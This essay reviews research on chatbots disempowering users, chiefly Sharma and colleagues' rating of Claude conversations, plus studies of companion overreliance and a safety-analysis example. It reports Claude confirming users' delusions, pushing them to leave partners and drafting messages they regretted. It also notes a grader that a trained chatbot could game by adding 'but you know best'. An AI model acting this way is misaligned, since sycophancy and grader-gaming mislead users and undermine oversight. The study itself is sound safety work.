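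A transcript seldom shows what a user values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this potential with that in a visit to a doctor, who controls access to medicines and shapes what patients understand about their health. The doctor could disempower a patient, depending on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers their best interest. Disempowerment is "actualised" when the user adopts a false belief, or makes a judgement or takes an action that conflicts with their values. Signs of this include regretting a message and acting on a false belief.

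### Classifying 1.5 million conversations

The sample came from consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first filtered out conversations that had little to do with the subject, such as technical work, and those in which the user had malicious intent. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total.

Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" for the three kinds of distortion. It also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make distortion more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it in daily life, and vulnerability, such as a personal crisis. If the potential for distortion was at least moderate, it also looked for signs that distortion had occurred. Software grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so the researchers could study patterns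 without reading private exchanges.

The table combines approximate rates from the paper and from Anthropic's own account of it.

| Distortion of | What "severe" means | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Actualised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms delusions or invents information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | User systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
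| Actions | User hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating in 74% of the 350 comparisons and came within one level in 96%. But an error of one level can matter a lot. For actions, moderate ratings were about 50 times as common as severe ones, so if the model had wrongly raised just 2% of moderate cases to severe, that would account for roughly all the severe cases it reported. Errors in the other direction could hide severe cases. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

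Even a low rate can affect many people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk was concentrated in certain topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

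### What users did with the answers

In severe cases of belief distortion, Claude used words such as "CONFIRMED" to endorse users' claims that a conspiracy was persecuting them or they had a divine identity. Users built on each confirmation, and most of these conversations escalated. In the cases about values, Claude labelled users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, without helping them work out what they wanted from a relationship. In the cases about actions, it wrote complete messages to partners and relatives, sometimes with instructions on when to send them. Users often accepted the wording unchanged and came back for the next message.

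The study found actualised distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720; 95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%) and of actions in 0.018% (about 270; 0.016% to 0.021%). Some users apparently ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of beliefs that Claude had endorsed. Others regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

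The study found no actualised distortion of value judgements in this sample, but this is weak evidence that none occurred. It could detect harm only when signs of it appeared in the same conversation, and someone who leaves a partner and regrets it six months later has little reason to tell the chatbot. A change in values is also especially hard to notice, because people judge it by the values they now hold. In addition, the researchers could not find any real examples for refining the values classifier, though they had a handful for the belief and action classifiers. A separate sample of user-rated conversations does seem to have included some cases, since the paper reports their ratings.

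For the same reason, the rates for beliefs and actions are probably too low, as Sharma and colleagues argue, although false positives could offset some of the difference.

Anthropic supplied the conversations, the models that rated them and two of the four authors. Outsiders cannot re-examine the transcripts, and a Claude model might share blind spots with the Claude models it was rating. However, the results are unflattering to the company, and the researchers published their rating instructions so that others could repeat the analysis on a different chatbot.

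### User ratings and the rise during 2025

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, the researchers studied changes over time using a sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with at least moderate potential for disempowerment rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Cases of actualised disempowerment became more common in the summer and then fell.

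The cause of the rise is unclear. It coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 but took place over several months, so the new models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Conversations on high-risk topics became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have grown more willing to discuss personal matters. Better models may also have led to fewer complaints about simple mistakes, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of those that users rated. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models, so sycophancy alone is unlikely to be the cause.

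Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Approval was below average when their values or actions had actually been distorted, and users often expressed regret in these cases. But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. A developer who trains on ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, could therefore detect some of the messages users regretted while missing their delusions.

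### Overreliance on AI companions

Some people use chatbots for company as well as advice. Character.AI and Replika let users talk to an AI character as a friend, partner or therapist. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li et al., 2026) presents a taxonomy for such relationships, drawn from earlier research. It lists 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance, such as letting the AI decide whether one's feelings are justified, and separately lists 35 harms, such as loneliness, loss of autonomy and conflict. Researchers can therefore investigate whether the behaviours and harms go together instead of assuming that they do.

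Nguyen and colleagues applied the taxonomy to 114 transcripts donated by 110 adults, after removing those that consisted only of fictional role-play. Three to five annotators coded each transcript, and the team kept the codes that a majority supported. Before the annotators discussed their differences, median agreement was 0.76 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, which is reasonably good for such a subjective task. The team could not calculate agreement for 13 of the harms because no transcript contained a confirmed example.

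At least one of the behaviours appeared in 72 transcripts (63%), and at least one harm in 12 (10.5%). The most common behaviours were treating the AI as a genuine companion and sharing one's private life with it, and Nguyen and colleagues consider neither harmful in itself. Deferring to the AI on emotional judgements, which is closer to a loss of agency, appeared in 13 transcripts. The annotators found a loss of autonomy in two. A few people accounted for much of the behaviour, with five transcripts containing 61% of the relevant messages.

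The lists of behaviours and harms also overlap. Emotional dependence is on the first and dependency is on the second, so it isn't surprising that they often occurred together. Few of the transcripts covered long-term use. Among the 63 participants whose data had usable dates, the median history lasted 0.1 days, or less than three hours. This may be why the annotators found just one instance of a user returning compulsively.

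### Heavy use as a cause or a symptom

Both studies are observational. In the Claude conversations, distortion was generally more common when the amplifying factors were more severe. This may be because people in crisis ask for more direction, or because too much direction deepens the crisis. The same model also rated both distortion and amplifying factors from the same transcript, so a conversation that sounded troubled might have received high scores on every scale.

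*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a four-week randomised trial that researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran with 981 adults. The researchers assigned each participant to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Participants who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

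The trial does not show that heavy use caused these problems. The researchers randomised the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how much time to spend beyond a daily minimum, so lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one made people lonelier overall.

The randomised comparisons are better evidence of cause, and their results were mixed. For example, discussing personal topics slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended conversation but tended to reduce dependence. To measure the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to randomly assign how much people use the chatbot, perhaps by asking half of a group of heavy users to cut down. They would also need to measure agency, since someone can be lonely and still make their own decisions.

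Sharma and colleagues cite two other randomised trials of sustained AI use (Kirk et al.; Luettgau et al.), neither of which found lasting benefits for well-being. The title of the Luettgau paper begins *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. This makes it more plausible that a chatbot can affect what people do, but following advice is a loss of agency only if the advice replaces their own judgement.

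### An STPA of personal advice

Suppose a developer wants to analyze a general chatbot that people consult about their relationships. An STPA could include the following entries:

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | The user can no longer form their own beliefs and values or act on them |
| Hazard | The user regularly acts on the chatbot's judgement in personal matters without forming their own |
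| Unsafe control action | The chatbot provides a finished message to the user's partner when the user has already handed over many such decisions and has not said what they want |
| Loss scenario | The chatbot receives only the latest request, and the user's thanks look the same whether or not they thought about the message |
| Feedback requirement | The chatbot must obtain the user's own view before drafting, and the developer must learn, with the user's consent, how often they hand over such decisions and whether they later stand by them |

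The hazard could lead to a loss of user agency if the user gradually loses the confidence to decide alone. This condition is more specific than "the user depends on the chatbot", which would also cover someone who only wants their spelling corrected.

The chatbot's place in the control diagram can change, as the sepsis alert's can. If the user eventually sends every draft without reading it, the chatbot controls part of the relationship. This change comes from the user's habits rather than a hospital's rule, and the developer may never notice it.

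To meet the feedback requirement, the chatbot could ask what the user wants their partner to understand before it writes anything. Nguyen and colleagues suggest something similar for users who repeatedly defer to an AI companion, and also suggest offering several possibilities instead of one answer, but they have not tested either measure. A user in a hurry might type anything to get past the question, as students can with a tutor that asks them to show their working.

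A developer would also need a way to recognise repeated deference. Nguyen and colleagues tested three open language models as detectors and got satisfactory results for 12 of the 14 behaviours in at least one set-up. For emotional deference, the best detector had an F1 score of 0.93, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases found). But a fifth of the test messages showed the behaviour, compared with about 0.7% of users' messages in the full set. If precision and recall were both 93% in the test, the same error rates would make only about 27% of flags correct at the natural frequency. Half of the negative examples in the test were deliberately difficult, so the detector might do better in practice, but a developer should still not act on a single flag.

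### Difficulties in defining the hazard

A user who has lost agency may be entirely satisfied. A delayed question, like the one suggested for ChatGPT's ratings, could reveal regret over a message, but it would not reveal the loss of agency in a user who has adopted the chatbot's values and now approves of their decision because of them.

Analysts can also disagree about when reliance becomes excessive. Nguyen and colleagues explain that research on AI-assisted decisions has a fairly clear threshold, which a user crosses by accepting a wrong or harmful output. Emotional support has no equivalent threshold, so they look for reliance that is compulsive, excludes other people or reduces autonomy. An analyst still has to judge when a user's reliance has these qualities.

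One group of Claude users whom the model rated as severely dependent asked questions such as whether to shower or eat first. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which students with conditions such as ADHD commonly used ChatGPT when they had trouble concentrating or organising their thoughts. Letting a chatbot order the morning's tasks could leave someone with these difficulties more energy for decisions they care about, so the transcript alone may not show whether the chatbot is supporting that person's agency or replacing it.

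Severity is no easier to score. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks. "Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but only 20th by severity. The paper suggests that its severity scale may not capture everything the experts worried about. The scale defined levels of harm by measures such as deaths and financial losses, as well as by less tangible effects on society. A typical FMEA severity scale would have much the same problem, since a user who has stopped making their own decisions may be healthy, employed and no poorer.

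Loss of agency is also hard to detect because every reply may be reasonable. For example, a user might ask a chatbot each evening how to answer a text from their sister and get a kind, sensible suggestion. Neither an FMEA of the function "draft a reply" nor a reviewer checking the drafts one by one would find a failure. But after a year, the user may be unable to answer their sister without help. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. A rule that flagged only escalation could also miss them, because most of the conversations with potential to distort values or actions stayed at a stable level.

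The same advice can support one person's judgement and replace another's. Suppose a chatbot tells two users to turn down a job offer. One has spent a week comparing the offer with their current job and wants to test their conclusion, while the other wants someone else to decide. Whether the advice supports or replaces a user's judgement depends mostly on what the user does before and after reading it.

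An automatic grader may miss this and respond to the wording. In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues used Claude to grade whether replies supported disempowerment. The grader sometimes gave different verdicts on the same advice solely because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". A developer who used that grader to train a chatbot could end up with one that scores well by adding the phrase while still making the decision for the user.

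### The objection that this is paternalistic

An adult who asks a chatbot how to answer a message has made a choice, much like someone who consults a friend, a priest or an astrologer, and nobody analyzes those consultations as hazards. Anthropic describes users as "voluntarily ceding" their agency. An analyst who calls this a hazard could be accused of replacing the user's values with someone else's, which is what the analysis is supposed to prevent.

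The objection is especially strong for people with little other support. Nguyen and colleagues accept that calling a pattern overreliance can involve assumptions about how people should seek help and share intimacy. They also warn that a false alarm could disrupt a relationship the user finds supportive.

Calling something a hazard places a duty on the designer, not the user. People may still use stairs that have a loose handrail. The standard for judging a loss of agency can also come from the user's own values. Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as disempowering in itself, because people may knowingly give authority to someone else. They ask whether the person's beliefs are accurate and whether their decisions fit their values. Some of the Claude users in their study said that a message they had sent did not fit their own values. A designer can respect a decision to delegate while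 making sure the user knows they are delegating and can easily stop.

This reply is less convincing when only the user's values have changed. An analyst can check a false belief against the facts and cite the user's own words about a regretted message. If the user's priorities have shifted and they are content with the result, the analyst has neither kind of evidence. People also change their values for good reasons after talking to others. To call the change a loss, the analyst would have to claim to know the user's real values better than the user does.

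Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive interventions need stronger evidence. If the system has misjudged a user, asking for their view before drafting a message does little harm, but cutting off access or alerting a third party could do a great deal. Monitoring is also intrusive, because a record of everything a person has delegated to a chatbot would be an intimate profile that a company could use to keep them engaged. Developers could let users keep that record themselves and decide whether to look at it. In an acute crisis, however, Sharma and colleagues say that immediate safety should come before empowerment.

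Researchers could test the gentler measures without settling the philosophical dispute. They could randomly assign consenting users to an ordinary chatbot or one that asks for their view first, and follow both groups for six months. At the start and end, participants would work through a few personal dilemmas without AI. Several weeks later, they would say whether they still agreed with their decisions and could explain them. Having participants judge their own decisions partly answers the charge of paternalism, although a change in their values could still go unnoticed.
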